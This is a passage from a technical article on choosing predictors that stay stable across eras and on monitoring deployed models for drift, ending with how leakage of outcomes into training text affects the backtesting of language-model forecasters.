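The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The data must include all the direct causes, and the differences between eras may affect the outcome only through those causes. The noise must have the same distribution in every era, and the outcome must not influence its own causes. The analyst also can't define eras by the outcome, for example by separating good years from bad ones. If there are hidden common causes, the method can guarantee only that the predictors it returns are direct or indirect causes,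 and only under further conditions.

The method often returns no predictors, sometimes because the data contain too little change to identify the causes. If rain had varied equally in both eras, sales would have had the same distribution in both, so the empty set would have passed and the intersection would have been empty. The result can also be empty because the relationship itself has changed. When the rival opens across the street, sales respond differently to rain, so every set fails. An analyst can tell these two cases apart by checking whether any set passed. An empty result is also likely when predictors are closely correlated. If income alone and rent alone both pass, the intersection contains neither.

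Testing every set also quickly becomes impractical. Ten predictors have 1,024 possible sets and 30 have over a billion, so an analyst with many predictors has to shorten the list first.

Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, extended the method to time-ordered data without known eras. Their version compares many possible blocks of time, then simulates data with a constant relationship to find how large the differences would become by chance. They warn against checking only whether the errors of a single regression change over time. If a slope is 1 for 100 observations and −1 for the next 100, one regression on all 200 has a slope of about zero, and its errors look the same throughout. Regressing those errors on the predictor separately in each half reveals slopes of 1 and −1.

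Pfister and colleagues looked for causes of monthly changes in the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc from 1999 to 2017. Of nine candidates, Swiss GDP and the share of foreign currency investments in the Swiss central bank's assets had the strongest support. Both were significant at the 5% level in some tests, but neither was in others. The result for currency investments is plausible because the bank buys foreign currency to weaken the franc. The GDP result is more doubtful because the GDP series was in euros and had been adjusted using the exchange rate, so it partly contained the outcome.

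### Decision trees that check each era

Invariant causal prediction is mainly for models with few predictors. DeLise (2024), in *Era Splitting*, applied a similar idea to gradient-boosted decision trees, which add together many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. A tree repeatedly splits cases into two groups, such as incomes above and below £30,000, and predicts the average of each group. Normally it chooses the split that most improves the fit to all the data together. Without regularization, the improvement is

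G = n_L n_R / [2(n_L + n_R)] × (m_L − m_R)²

where n_L and n_R are the numbers of cases on the left and right of the split, and m_L and m_R are the average errors still to be explained. DeLise gives an example with four cases.

| Era | Error to explain | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The usual criterion splits predictor A between 2 and 3, for a gain of 2. But this split only separates the two eras, and doesn't distinguish between cases within either one. Era splitting calculates G in each era and averages the results, and it allows only splits that put cases from every era on both sides. It therefore splits predictor B between 2 and 3, for a gain of 0.25 in each era. An adjustable setting can move the criterion from the average toward the smallest gain in any era, which favors splits that help in every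 era.

Because G squares the difference between the two sides, the era splitting score doesn't depend on which side is higher. Suppose the left side is higher by 2 in two eras and lower by 2 in two others. If all the groups are the same size, the pooled gain is zero, but era splitting gives this split the same score as one where the left side is higher by 2 in all four eras. It can therefore choose a predictor whose relationship with the outcome has reversed, which the ordinary criterion would not have chosen.

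Directional era splitting fixes this by scoring a split only on how consistently its direction holds across eras. The score is the absolute difference between the number of eras in which the left side is higher and the number in which the right side is higher, divided by the total number of eras. With four eras, a split scores 1 if all four agree, 0.5 if three agree, and 0 if they divide evenly. The weakness is that the score ignores the size of the difference between the two sides. A worthless split has a one in eight chance of pointing the same way in all four eras, so among 244 worthless predictors with one candidate split each, about 30 would get a perfect score.

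DeLise tested both criteria on data from Numerai, a hedge fund that gives disguised stock market data to contestants and collects their predictions. Each row describes one stock in one week. He used 244 predictors and divided more than 1,000 weeks into five blocks of about four years, training on the first four blocks and testing on the last. He also tested the criteria on tumour images from different hospitals, and on artificial data with an easy but misleading pattern that was missing from the test data.

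| Test | Ordinary splitting | Era splitting | Directional era splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerai, average weekly correlation with the outcome | 0.0236 | 0.0203 | 0.0265 |
| Tumour images, accuracy | 60% | 65% | 78% |
| Artificial data, accuracy | 52% | 88% | 96% |

The Numerai result is much less convincing than the other two. Era splitting did worse than the ordinary method, and directional splitting improved the correlation by only 0.0029. These figures are each method's best test score among 15 to 20 random settings, so the search inflates them. Each outcome also covers about four weeks, so the weeks in the test period aren't independent. In a separate comparison, directional splitting scored 0.0271 and a well-known benchmark model scored 0.0261. Numerai partly funded the research.

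With either new criterion, the trees fit the training data less closely than with the ordinary one, and that alone can reduce overfitting. To find out whether the era labels matter, a researcher could shuffle them among the rows and train again. If the improvement remained, it wouldn't be evidence that the trees had found more stable relationships. Checking each era also slows training, by a factor of about 1,000 if each of 1,000 weeks is its own era.

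Moneda and Mauá (2022), in *Time Robust Trees*, replace the usual splitting criterion for classification with one based on how a split separates the classes over time. They report better long-term results on real data, but acknowledge that methods which look for stable relationships may lose short-term accuracy. Liao, Wu and Yan (2024), in *Invariant Random Forest*, instead penalize splits that behave differently across eras, and report better results than ordinary tree models on both artificial and real data. The penalty seems preferable when an unstable predictor is still very useful, because a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh it, whereas directional era splitting has no such trade-off.

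### Invariant risk minimization

Choosing among recorded predictors doesn't help much with images, because no single pixel has a stable meaning. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization for models that construct their own features, such as neural networks. The method is meant to find features for which the same final prediction rule is best in every era. In practice, training minimizes the average error plus a penalty based on how quickly each era's error would change if the model's output were rescaled.

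For a model that predicts bx when the true slope is β and x has variance 1, the mean squared error changes at a rate of 2b(b − β) as the predictions are scaled up, and the penalty is the square of this rate. Suppose β is 1 in one era and 0.4 in another. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both gives b = 0.7, with a penalty of 0.18 in each era. Setting b to zero removes the penalty, so a large enough penalty will make the model drop the predictor. But the model with b = 0.7 has a lower mean squared error than predicting the average in both eras, by 0.91 and 0.07.

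Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved in 2020 that the method can rely on unstable features even in a linear setting unless there are more eras than such features. With nonlinear models, it may do no better than ordinary training when the new data differ enough from the training data. The same year, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ordinary training was about as accurate on average as specialized methods, including this one, on a set of image benchmarks. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) points out that an invariant predictor is the best choice for new data only under additional conditions.

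Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, blame the kind of stability that the method requires. It keeps the expected outcome constant for a given feature, and they propose keeping the expected feature constant for a given outcome instead. In the clinic example, the epidemic changed the chance of flu given a fever but not the chance of fever given flu, so a method with the original requirement would reject fever even though it is still a useful predictor. Their version did much better than standard invariant risk minimization in their image experiments.

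### What stability costs

Using only stable predictors can make forecasts less accurate, as the kiosk's wrappers show. With rain alone, the squared error is 1 in both eras. Adding wrappers lowers the error to 0.5 in the first era. In the second, the model with both predictors has an error of 1.25 if it stays frozen and 0.8 if the owner refits it. So with refitting, the unstable predictor improves the forecasts in both eras. Even the frozen model's average error over the two eras, 0.875, is lower than the error with rain alone.

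Suppose a predictor with variance 1 has a slope that varies between eras around an average of μ. Compared with dropping the predictor, using μ as its coefficient lowers the squared error by μ² on average, no matter how much the slope varies. If μ is 0.5 and the slopes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average gain is 0.25, although the predictor makes forecasts worse in 31% of eras. The variation reduces the average gain when the analyst has to estimate μ. With two large eras to learn from, the gain falls to 0.125, and multiplying the estimated coefficient by two-thirds raises it to 0.167.

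The strongest reason to discard unstable predictors is to avoid very bad results. *WOODS* (2022), a set of benchmarks for data that change over time, notes that the best predictor based on causes minimizes the worst-case error under many kinds of shift. If the litter from other shops keeps growing, the error of the frozen model with wrappers grows without limit and exceeds that of the rain-only model once the litter's variance passes 3. A hospital might reasonably accept less accurate forecasts in normal times to avoid such failures, while a shop that refits its model every week has less reason to.

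An unstable predictor may also be most useful in unusual conditions. Rossi cites work by Serena Ng and Jonathan Wright, who found that the predictors that would have helped in the 2007–09 recession differed from those that helped in normal times. An analyst who kept only predictors that worked in every era could have discarded the ones useful in the recession.

### Why past stability may not last

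A predictor may have been stable only because nothing has yet disturbed it. Suppose the new shop had not opened, so that the amount of other litter stayed the same and only the rain changed. The regression on rain and wrappers would then have had two coefficients of 0.5 and an error variance of 0.5 in both eras. Invariant causal prediction would still have returned only rain, because the regression on rain alone would also have passed. But an analyst who chose the most accurate of the stable models would have included wrappers, and the model would have become less accurate when a shop later opened. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance* (2023) similarly argues that reducing the differences between observed settings doesn't ensure that a neural network will perform well in unseen ones.

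Causes can also become less useful predictors, as rain did for the kiosk after the rival opened. Invariant causal prediction relies on such changes not happening, but one can happen in the next era even if none happened in any past era.

A long record of stability gives only limited assurance that a predictor will keep working. If a predictor has worked in all of five independent eras, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of failing in the next is 45%. After 20 such eras, the limit is still 14%. Both figures assume that the next era is drawn from the same range of conditions as the past ones, and that the analyst didn't pick the predictor from a large group because of its perfect record.

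## Monitoring a model in use

A team running a model gets outcomes a few at a time, often months late, whereas an analyst with past data can wait for all the outcomes and test once. The team wants to detect a failure early without reacting to every bad week.

### Testing every week

Suppose a team tests its model's error every Monday on the past week's cases, at the 5% level, and the model never gets worse. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the team should expect two or three. A Bonferroni correction would lower the level to 0.05/52, about 0.001. The team would then need about two and a half times as many cases each week to keep the same chance of detecting a real change, and the first year's tests would use up the entire 5% allowance for false alarms.

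Pooling all the data since launch makes better use of the evidence, but repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence bound still causes too many false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a bound meant to fail 10% of the time. When they recalculated it as data came in, the share of runs where it had failed at least once soon rose above 10%.

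The method uses held-out cases to calculate an upper bound on the model's original error. It also calculates a lower bound on the live error that holds at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance the user chooses, such as 5 percentage points.

The team can get a bound of this kind by imagining a gambler who bets against the model. Suppose the upper bound on the original error is 10% and, allowing for the tolerance, the team wants an alarm only if the live error exceeds 15%. The gambler starts with £1, which is multiplied by 1.85 after each wrong prediction and by 0.85 after each correct one. At an error rate of 15% the bets are fair, because 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1. Fair bets have at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever turning £1 into £40. The team can therefore check after every case and raise an alarm at £40, with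 at most a 2.5% chance of a false alarm over the model's whole life. Allowing another 2.5% for the chance that the bound on the original error was too low gives 5% in total.

If the live error rate is 25%, the alarm takes about 120 cases to sound. At 18%, these stakes would lose over time, and even the best fixed stakes would need about 1,100 cases, so practical versions adjust the stakes as results arrive. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method's expected delay shrinks as the harm grows.

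Because of the tolerance, the method doesn't flag changes that raise the error only a little. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it distorted ones. Of the distortions they tried, which included blurring the images and drawing a zigzag across them, only moving the digits sideways consistently raised the error by more than the tolerance of 10 points, even though it looks harmless to a person.

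The guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with a known maximum, which squared error lacks unless the outcomes are bounded. If the error varies over time, the method tests the average error since launch, so it can be slow to detect a recent rise. If a model has an error of 10% for 5,000 cases and 30% after that, the average passes 15% only after another 1,667 cases. The team can start a new test every week and act on the first alarm from any of them, but this changes the guarantee. If each test has a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, false alarms come at least 100 weeks apart on average, but a model that stays in use long enough will probably have one.

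### DDM and ADWIN

Many commonly used drift detectors are variations on two older methods, DDM and ADWIN. Both look for a change in the error rate and need no fixed standard to compare it with.

*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) describes the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which monitors a stream of right and wrong predictions. After i cases, let p be the share of errors so far and s = √(p(1 − p)/i) its standard error. DDM stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min. After signalling drift, it trains a new model on the cases since the warning. If the error falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

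A decision tree trained on all the past data on Australian electricity prices had an error of 18.7% in predicting price movements on the last day. When DDM chose the training data, the error was 10.4%, as low as the best result from an exhaustive search over starting dates. DDM also found no drift in census data from a single date, where none was expected, but this is only one dataset. Its thresholds are easier to cross than they look, because the standard error s appears on both sides of the comparison. DDM declares drift when the error rate has risen by only about two standard errors, and it checks after every case.

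Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent results and adjusts its length. ADWIN compares the average of the older part of the window with that of the newer part, for many possible splits. It discards the older part if the averages differ by more than

√[ln(4n/δ) / 2 × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)]

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of cases in the two parts, n is their sum and δ is the allowed rate of false alarms. The logarithm corrects for the number of splits.

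Suppose the error rate jumps from 10% to 30%. Ignoring random variation and setting δ at 5%, the methods need this many new cases to react:

| Method | Change after 1,000 cases | Change after 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 104 | 308 |
| ADWIN | 167 | 174 |

DDM detects changes more slowly as its history grows, because new errors have less effect on an average over all cases. ADWIN's delay hardly changes, and practical versions use a lower threshold and detect changes sooner. But once ADWIN has dropped the old results, the worse error rate becomes its baseline. That suits a system that refits its model after every alarm. A team that leaves the model frozen also needs a test against a fixed standard, such as Podkopaev and Ramdas's.

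### What to log

All of these methods usually track the model's total error, which can hide the failure of a predictor. In the running example, the predictor's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.4, which adds 0.36 to the squared error. If the noise variance also falls from 1 to 0.64, the total stays at 1, even though the frozen model would now have a lower error without the predictor.

To notice this, a team has to save more than forecasts and outcomes.

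| Saved for each case | Use |
|---|---|
| Input values as the model received them | Checking the inputs and refitting later |
| Model version and forecast | Total error |
| Forecast without the predictor | The frozen model's gain from the predictor |
| Forecasts from two refitted models, with and without the predictor | The predictor's worth after refitting |
| Action taken, and whether it was chosen at random | Separating the predictor's effect from the action's |
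| Outcome and its arrival date | Outcome delay |

The forecast without the predictor, f₀, is the model's average forecast over many shuffles of that predictor, as described earlier. If f is the ordinary forecast and y the outcome, the gain in one case is

d = (y − f₀)² − (y − f)²

For example, with f = 1.5, f₀ = 0 and y = 0.6, d is 0.36 − 0.81 = −0.45, so the predictor made this forecast worse. In the example with less noise, the average of d falls from 1 to −0.2 while the total error stays the same.

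The team should calculate the refitted models' forecasts before the outcome is known, so that the comparison is out-of-sample. Nobody needs to act on these forecasts, and running two extra models usually takes little compute.

The sequential test can also track d. If the outcome is yes or no and the forecasts are probabilities, d lies between −1 and 1, so (1 − d)/2 lies between 0 and 1. The average of (1 − d)/2 exceeds one half exactly when the predictor is making the forecasts worse, so the team can bet against the hypothesis that this average is one half or less. If the team monitors ten predictors, it should give each test a tenth of the allowed false alarm rate.

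### Outcomes that arrive late

Google Flu Trends tried to anticipate figures that came out within two weeks, so outcome delay can't explain its years of errors. The delay is much longer for other models. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) notes that banks learn of card fraud days or weeks later, when customers report it, while clinical outcomes can take months or years. Regulated firms then need more time to approve a new model. Altogether, six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation.

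A sequential test remains valid when outcomes arrive in late batches, but its alarm is delayed by the same amount. The first outcomes to arrive pose a harder problem because they are rarely typical. Suppose 10% of a bank's loans default within a year, at an even rate. After three months, 2.5% have defaulted and no borrower has finished repaying. The bank would calculate a default rate of 2.5% if it counted every other loan as good, but 100% if it counted only loans with a final result.

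Comparing loans at the same age avoids both mistakes. If 2.5% of earlier loans had defaulted after three months and 4% of the new ones have, the bank has a warning nine months before the final figures. But it can't yet tell whether more borrowers will default or the same number are defaulting sooner.

In fraud detection, the model affects which outcomes arrive early. Investigators check the transactions that the model flags, so the bank learns about those within days and about the rest only when customers complain. Early results therefore show how many alerts were right but include almost none of the fraud that the model missed. If criminals find a method that the model rates as safe, the early figures can look normal for weeks.

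### When the forecast changes the outcome

Suppose 40% of hospital patients with a certain blood marker deteriorate if untreated, compared with 10% of other patients. The hospital introduces a model that raises an alert for patients with the marker, and doctors give them a treatment that halves the risk. Now only 20% of them deteriorate. The difference between the groups has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10, and the model, which still forecasts 40%, seems badly wrong. If the treatment cut the risk by three-quarters, the marker would look useless, because both groups would deteriorate at the same rate.

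Refitting the model in this situation can be dangerous. A model refitted to the new data assigns a risk of 20% to patients with the marker. If alerts require a risk above 25%, they stop, the doctors no longer treat these patients, and 40% of them deteriorate again. The marker still predicted what happens without treatment as well as before, but the hospital had treated every patient with the marker, so its records contain no recent examples of untreated ones. A central bank that keeps inflation flat by acting on a good predictor has the same problem.

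A model's use can also make a predictor look better than it is. Suppose 10% of restaurants break hygiene rules, whatever their predicted risk. If inspectors visit 80% of the restaurants that a model flags and 20% of the others, they record violations at 8% of the flagged restaurants and 2% of the rest. The predictor seems to identify restaurants with four times the risk, though both groups break the rules equally often. Comparing only the inspected restaurants would remove this error, but not if inspectors also searched flagged restaurants more thoroughly.

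The most reliable remedy is a randomized holdout, a random share of cases in which nobody acts on the forecast. If the hospital withholds the alert for 100 of 1,000 patients with the marker, about 40 of the 100 will deteriorate, which shows that the marker still works. Only about 20 would have deteriorated with the alert, so the holdout leads to about 20 extra cases. The standard error of the estimated risk is 4.9 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 40% from 25%. A holdout of 20 patients would lead to only about four extra cases, but its standard error of 11 points would be too large to distinguish those risks.

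Few hospitals could justify withholding a treatment they know works. A hospital can instead limit the holdout to patients just above the alert threshold, for whom the benefit is least certain, though the result then applies only to those patients. It can also introduce the alert at different times in randomly chosen wards, or judge the marker by a test taken before treatment starts.

A lender can run a holdout by approving some applicants whom the model would reject, since the lender otherwise never learns whether they would have repaid. If 30% of them default at a cost of £5,000 each and the rest bring in £500 each, 100 such loans cost the lender £115,000 overall. An online shop that shows random products to 1% of its visitors may lose almost nothing, so it has little reason not to run a holdout.

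### What nobody can detect without outcomes

Some teams get no outcomes for months and can examine only the inputs and the model's forecasts, which provide limited information.

Let x be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let y = x at first. A frozen model that forecasts y as x makes no errors. Then the truth changes to y = 1 − x. The distribution of x is the same as before, and so is the distribution of y, because for any c between 0 and 1,

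P(1 − x ≤ c) = P(x ≥ 1 − c) = c

which is also the probability that x ≤ c. Yet the model's mean squared error has gone from 0 to 1/3, four times the error of always forecasting 0.5.

This change doesn't affect the distribution of anything a monitor calculates from the inputs and the frozen model. Such a monitor is therefore as likely to raise a false alarm before the change as it is to detect the change afterward. Publishing the average outcome each week wouldn't help either. The team needs outcomes matched to their inputs, and here a single pair, such as x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, would be enough.

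Solozobov found this limit when he altered data on about 590,000 card transactions in various ways and monitored them without using outcomes. The combined monitor detected every input shift but missed shifts in the relationship between inputs and outcomes that left the inputs unchanged. Fraudsters have a reason to cause such shifts because they try to make their transactions look like everyone else's.

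### What each method has to assume

Some changes can be detected in the inputs, and several methods use them to judge whether the model has become worse. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) points out that no method can estimate performance without outcomes if any kind of shift is possible, so each method depends on an assumption about the shift.

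Input-drift scores make the weakest assumptions, because they measure only how much the inputs have changed. Banks often use one called the population stability index (PSI). It is the sum of (q − p) ln(q/p) over all categories, where p is a category's old share of cases and q is its new share. Many firms treat a value above 0.2 as significant, a convention that Solozobov says has no theoretical basis.

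Reweighting the old cases to match the new mix of inputs gives the correct error rate only if the relationship between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed and the old data include every kind of new case. For the bank with groups A and B, reweighting would give an error rate of 20%, when the true rate is 25%.

Decker and colleagues' method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), pairs new cases with old ones so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. It estimates the model's error on the new cases by assuming that each has the same outcome as its partner. To find which predictors are responsible for a change in error, it returns different sets of them to their old values and uses Shapley values to divide the change among them. If the chance of any outcome differs by at most ε between partners, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the estimate is within 2ε of the true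 error.

These methods behave differently in the umbrella kiosk example. The table includes the two changes from earlier and a third, a faulty sensor that records half of the rainy days as dry. The last two rows give estimates of the frozen model's squared error.

| | Wet year | Rival opens | Faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True squared error | 0 | 125 | 122.5 |
| PSI | 0.42 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Reweighting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
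| Pairing, as in XPE | 367.5 | 0 | 122.5 |

The PSI is highest in the wet year, when the model is perfect, and below the usual threshold in both cases where the model fails. Pairing gets the faulty-sensor case exactly right, because it matches the extra "dry" days with old rainy days and assumes sales of 40. But in the wet year it makes the reverse match, treating 30 of every 100 days as dry days recorded as wet, and estimates a large error that doesn't exist.

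XPE is therefore suited to changes in how inputs are recorded, such as a dirty camera lens, and not to changes in which cases occur. Decker and colleagues state this assumption, and their main tests fit it. They distorted images to imitate damaged cameras, and their pairing found the right label more than 85% of the time.

Confidence-based methods estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If a model gives 100 predictions a 90% chance of being right and another 100 a 60% chance, its expected accuracy is 75%. This works only while the probabilities are correct, meaning that 90% of the predictions rated at 90% turn out right. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of x, with x again uniform between 0 and 1, and this probability is correct at first. Its estimated and actual accuracy are both 75%. If the true probability becomes 1 − x, the actual accuracy falls to 25% but the estimate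 stays at 75%. Solozobov notes that such estimates typically become too optimistic after a relationship shift.

With many predictors and a lot of data, input-drift tests raise alarms almost constantly. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, compared card transactions from a training period with those from four later periods of 59,054 transactions each. In each later period, between 54% and 70% of the 376 predictors had changed significantly. But a fraud model trained on the first period showed no significant loss of accuracy in any of them.

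### Attributions that stay the same

Amazon and Google both offer tools that monitor a model's attributions and treat changes as a possible sign of trouble. However, a frozen model's attributions depend on the model and its inputs, not on the outcome, so they can't by themselves reveal a change in the relationship between a predictor and the outcome. For example, if a model learned y = x and the true relationship changes to y = 1 − x, its attribution for x = 0.9 is still +0.4 relative to the average forecast. A refitted model's attributions can reveal the change, but refitting requires outcomes.

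Attribution monitoring is a form of input monitoring that gives more weight to the inputs the model uses. This is somewhat useful because drift in a field the model ignores won't raise an alarm. But a predictor's attribution can grow even as the predictor gets worse. For example, if a new data supplier adds random errors with variance 0.5 to a predictor with variance 1, and the model's coefficient is 1, attribution size rises from 1 to 1.5 while the gain over the average falls from 1 to 0.5.

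If all the predictors become noisier together, their ranking by SHAP attribution may not change. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added random noise to a synthetic dataset. A random forest's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 95% to 85%, but the five predictors with the largest attributions stayed the same and in the same order. On the COMPAS data, noise in age and race raised the false positive rate for the protected group from 38% to 70%, but age was not among the top five attributions before or after.

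The rankings did change in some of Zafar and colleagues' other tests, so attributions can sometimes reveal such damage. They recommend combining attributions with a drift detector, a confidence-based estimate and a simple decision tree that approximates the model. That combination raised an alert in every test, including several where the AUC hardly changed. Without a test on stable data, nobody can tell how many of its alerts would be false.

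In Ozechi's real transaction data, attributions changed so little as the model's performance fell that a team watching them would have had little reason to worry. He used an isolation forest, which looks for unusual transactions without learning from fraud labels. Between the first and last of the four later periods, its F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of fraud caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The five most important predictors' share of the total attribution fell only from 0.18 to 0.17, and the importance rankings in neighbouring periods had correlations of 0.81 to 0.83.

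Ozechi also tested whether the attributions still described the model. He replaced each transaction's five most important predictors with typical values and measured how much the model's score changed. This effect shrank by 9%, so the attributions had become slightly less accurate. The study covers only one dataset and one type of model. The fraud rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7%, which lowers F1 even if the detector is as good as before, but this probably explains only a small part of the decline in F1.

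### When attributions change first

Attributions can give early warning of failure if the model has another predictor to fall back on. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, studied models that classify networks, such as groups of accounts linked by payments. In their simulations, a model could recognize the positive class from either of two patterns of links, A or B. When A gradually disappeared, the model kept classifying correctly from B, but its attributions moved away from A. The model failed only when B disappeared too.

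Szandala and Raczkowski defined failure as a drop in coverage, the share of predictions that contain the true label. Each prediction was a set of possible labels, calibrated to contain the true label 90% of the time. In four kinds of gradual change, with 30 runs of each, alarms based on the attributions came a median of 8 to 14.5 time steps before the failure. One of the four results depends on a second monitor, which they added after the first had missed the change.

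The alarm gave advance warning only in models that had a fallback. Szandala and Raczkowski tested for a fallback before any drift by deleting pattern A and checking the accuracy, which stayed above 96% in 18 of the 30 models. For these 18, the alarm came a median of 29 steps before the failure when A's part of the network disappeared. For the other 12, it typically came after the failure.

The same mechanism explains the missed failures. When both patterns vanished at once, there was no early warning. When the rest of the network became denser, the main monitor raised no alarm in any of the 30 runs, although coverage failed in every one. On real Bitcoin transactions, the monitor warned of an artificial two-stage change 27 steps ahead and raised no false alarms in 15 stable runs. But every monitor that did not use outcomes missed a real event in the same data, the sudden closure of a darknet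 market.

These results don't contradict the limit above, because the attributions changed only when the inputs did. When thresholds were set so that neither monitor gave false alarms on harmless changes, a simple input-drift score based on each account's number of links gave a median warning of 8 steps across the simulations, while the main attribution monitor gave 3. But at its default threshold, the input score gave a false alarm in 87% of the harmless runs. Monitoring attributions was therefore more selective than monitoring input drift, but it didn't give earlier warnings.

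A team can run a similar check on its own model by shuffling an important predictor in old data. If accuracy barely drops, the model can fall back on other predictors, and its attributions may change before it fails. This doesn't apply to linear models, because each attribution depends only on its own input and so can't shift to another predictor.

### A monitoring plan

Since fast signals are unreliable and reliable ones are slow, a team needs both, with a different response to each.

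| Signal | Available | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values, input drift, attributions | Same day | Check how the data were recorded and obtain more early outcomes |
| Random sample of early outcomes | Days or weeks | Investigate the model, and stop using the predictor if its gain is clearly negative |
| All outcomes | After the full delay | Find the cause, for instance with DISDE or SHIFT, and refit if necessary |
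| Randomized holdout | After the full delay | Decide whether a predictor has really weakened or people are acting on it |

The sample of early outcomes matters most because it is the only quick signal that can reveal a relationship shift. A bank can pay investigators to check some transactions immediately instead of waiting for complaints. With 40 outcomes a week, the betting test described above would detect an error rate of 25% in about three weeks.

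The sample must include cases the model does not flag. Suppose a bank's model flags 500 of 10,000 transactions a week, and investigators check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones at random. Each flagged transaction they check then represents 10, and each unflagged one represents 190. If they find 20 frauds among the flagged transactions and one among the unflagged, the estimated weekly total is 200 + 190 = 390. Because a single unflagged fraud adds 190 to the estimate, the bank should pool several weeks of checks before drawing conclusions about missed fraud. It should also check how often the investigators' early verdicts agree with the eventual outcomes.

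Alarm thresholds should depend on the cost of mistakes, not on a convention such as a 5% significance level or a PSI of 0.2. Suppose an unnecessary investigation costs £5,000, and a broken model loses £2,000 a week until the failure becomes clear from the full outcomes 12 weeks later. Investigating immediately saves £24,000 if the model is broken, so it is worthwhile if the probability of failure exceeds 5,000/(5,000 + 24,000), or about 17%.

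Suppose also that there is a 1% chance in any given week that the model has broken. If a monitor detects 80% of failures and has a false alarm rate of 5%, an alarm raises that probability to only 14%. This is too low to justify a full investigation, but it does justify spending £500 on 100 extra early outcomes, since the expected saving from catching a failure is over £3,000. With a stricter threshold that detects 60% of failures and has a false alarm rate of 1%, an alarm raises the probability to 38%, and the team should investigate immediately. If the broken model lost only £50 a week, the probability would have to exceed 89% to justify a full investigation, and the team could wait for the outcomes.

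## Applying the checks to language models and AI agents

Developers train a language model on a huge amount of text, and it answers a request by predicting which text should come next. An AI agent is a language model that can also use tools, such as a web browser or a file editor. Many of the earlier checks work for both. An analyst can still measure how strongly a cue affects the output, compare the results with a simple benchmark and look for changes at known dates. Dividing past data into eras is the first check to fail, because the model's training text may have included the "past" era's outcomes.

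### When the model has read the outcome

Suppose an analyst asks a model trained on text up to the end of 2024 to forecast, as of January 2023, whether a country will enter a recession that year. Even if the analyst leaves all later data out of the request, the model's training text probably described the country's 2023 economy many times.

Even a partial memory of the outcome can distort the result. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a contaminated forecast as a weighted average of an uncontaminated forecast and the true outcome. If the outcome has weight w, the squared error is (1 − w)² times that of the uncontaminated forecast. For example, an uncontaminated forecast of 40% for an event that happened has a squared error of 0.36. With w = 0.5, the forecast becomes 70% and the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

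Zhang and Stadie measured the effect directly by training two copies of a model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents stated the outcomes for one copy and left them out for the other. A single document per question lowered the mean squared error by about 0.01, 16 documents lowered it by about 0.04, and 64 lowered it by 0.063. For comparison, always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25.

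The usual check for leakage compares a model's accuracy on questions that resolved before its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, with its accuracy on later questions. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check can suggest leakage where there is none. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the outcomes should not have been in the training text. Four of the five still did significantly better, relative to human forecasters, on the earlier half of these questions, probably because a model has more background information about events just after its cutoff than about events a year later.

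Such background information should become outdated gradually, whereas memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. An analyst can therefore test for a break at a date fixed in advance by checking whether a model's accuracy drops suddenly at its cutoff, relative to models with other cutoffs. On programming problems with known publication dates, Zhang and Stadie found drops of 9.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at their own cutoffs. They found no significant drop at the five other dates they tried for each model.

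The evidence from forecasting questions is less clear. Four newer models showed no significant drop at their own cutoffs, but the test could easily have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11 in squared error. One of them, GPT-5.5, showed a drop of 0.078 when Zhang and Stadie compared it with forecasts that two related models had made before the outcomes existed. That estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference, because the comparison with other companies' models had given a drop of only 0.034. Also, only 60 questions lay on one side of the cutoff.

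The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a 2025 test that includes only questions with known answers can include this one only if the answer is no. At least 10% of the questions in one set they examined were trivial for this kind of reason.

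### Web searches with a date limit

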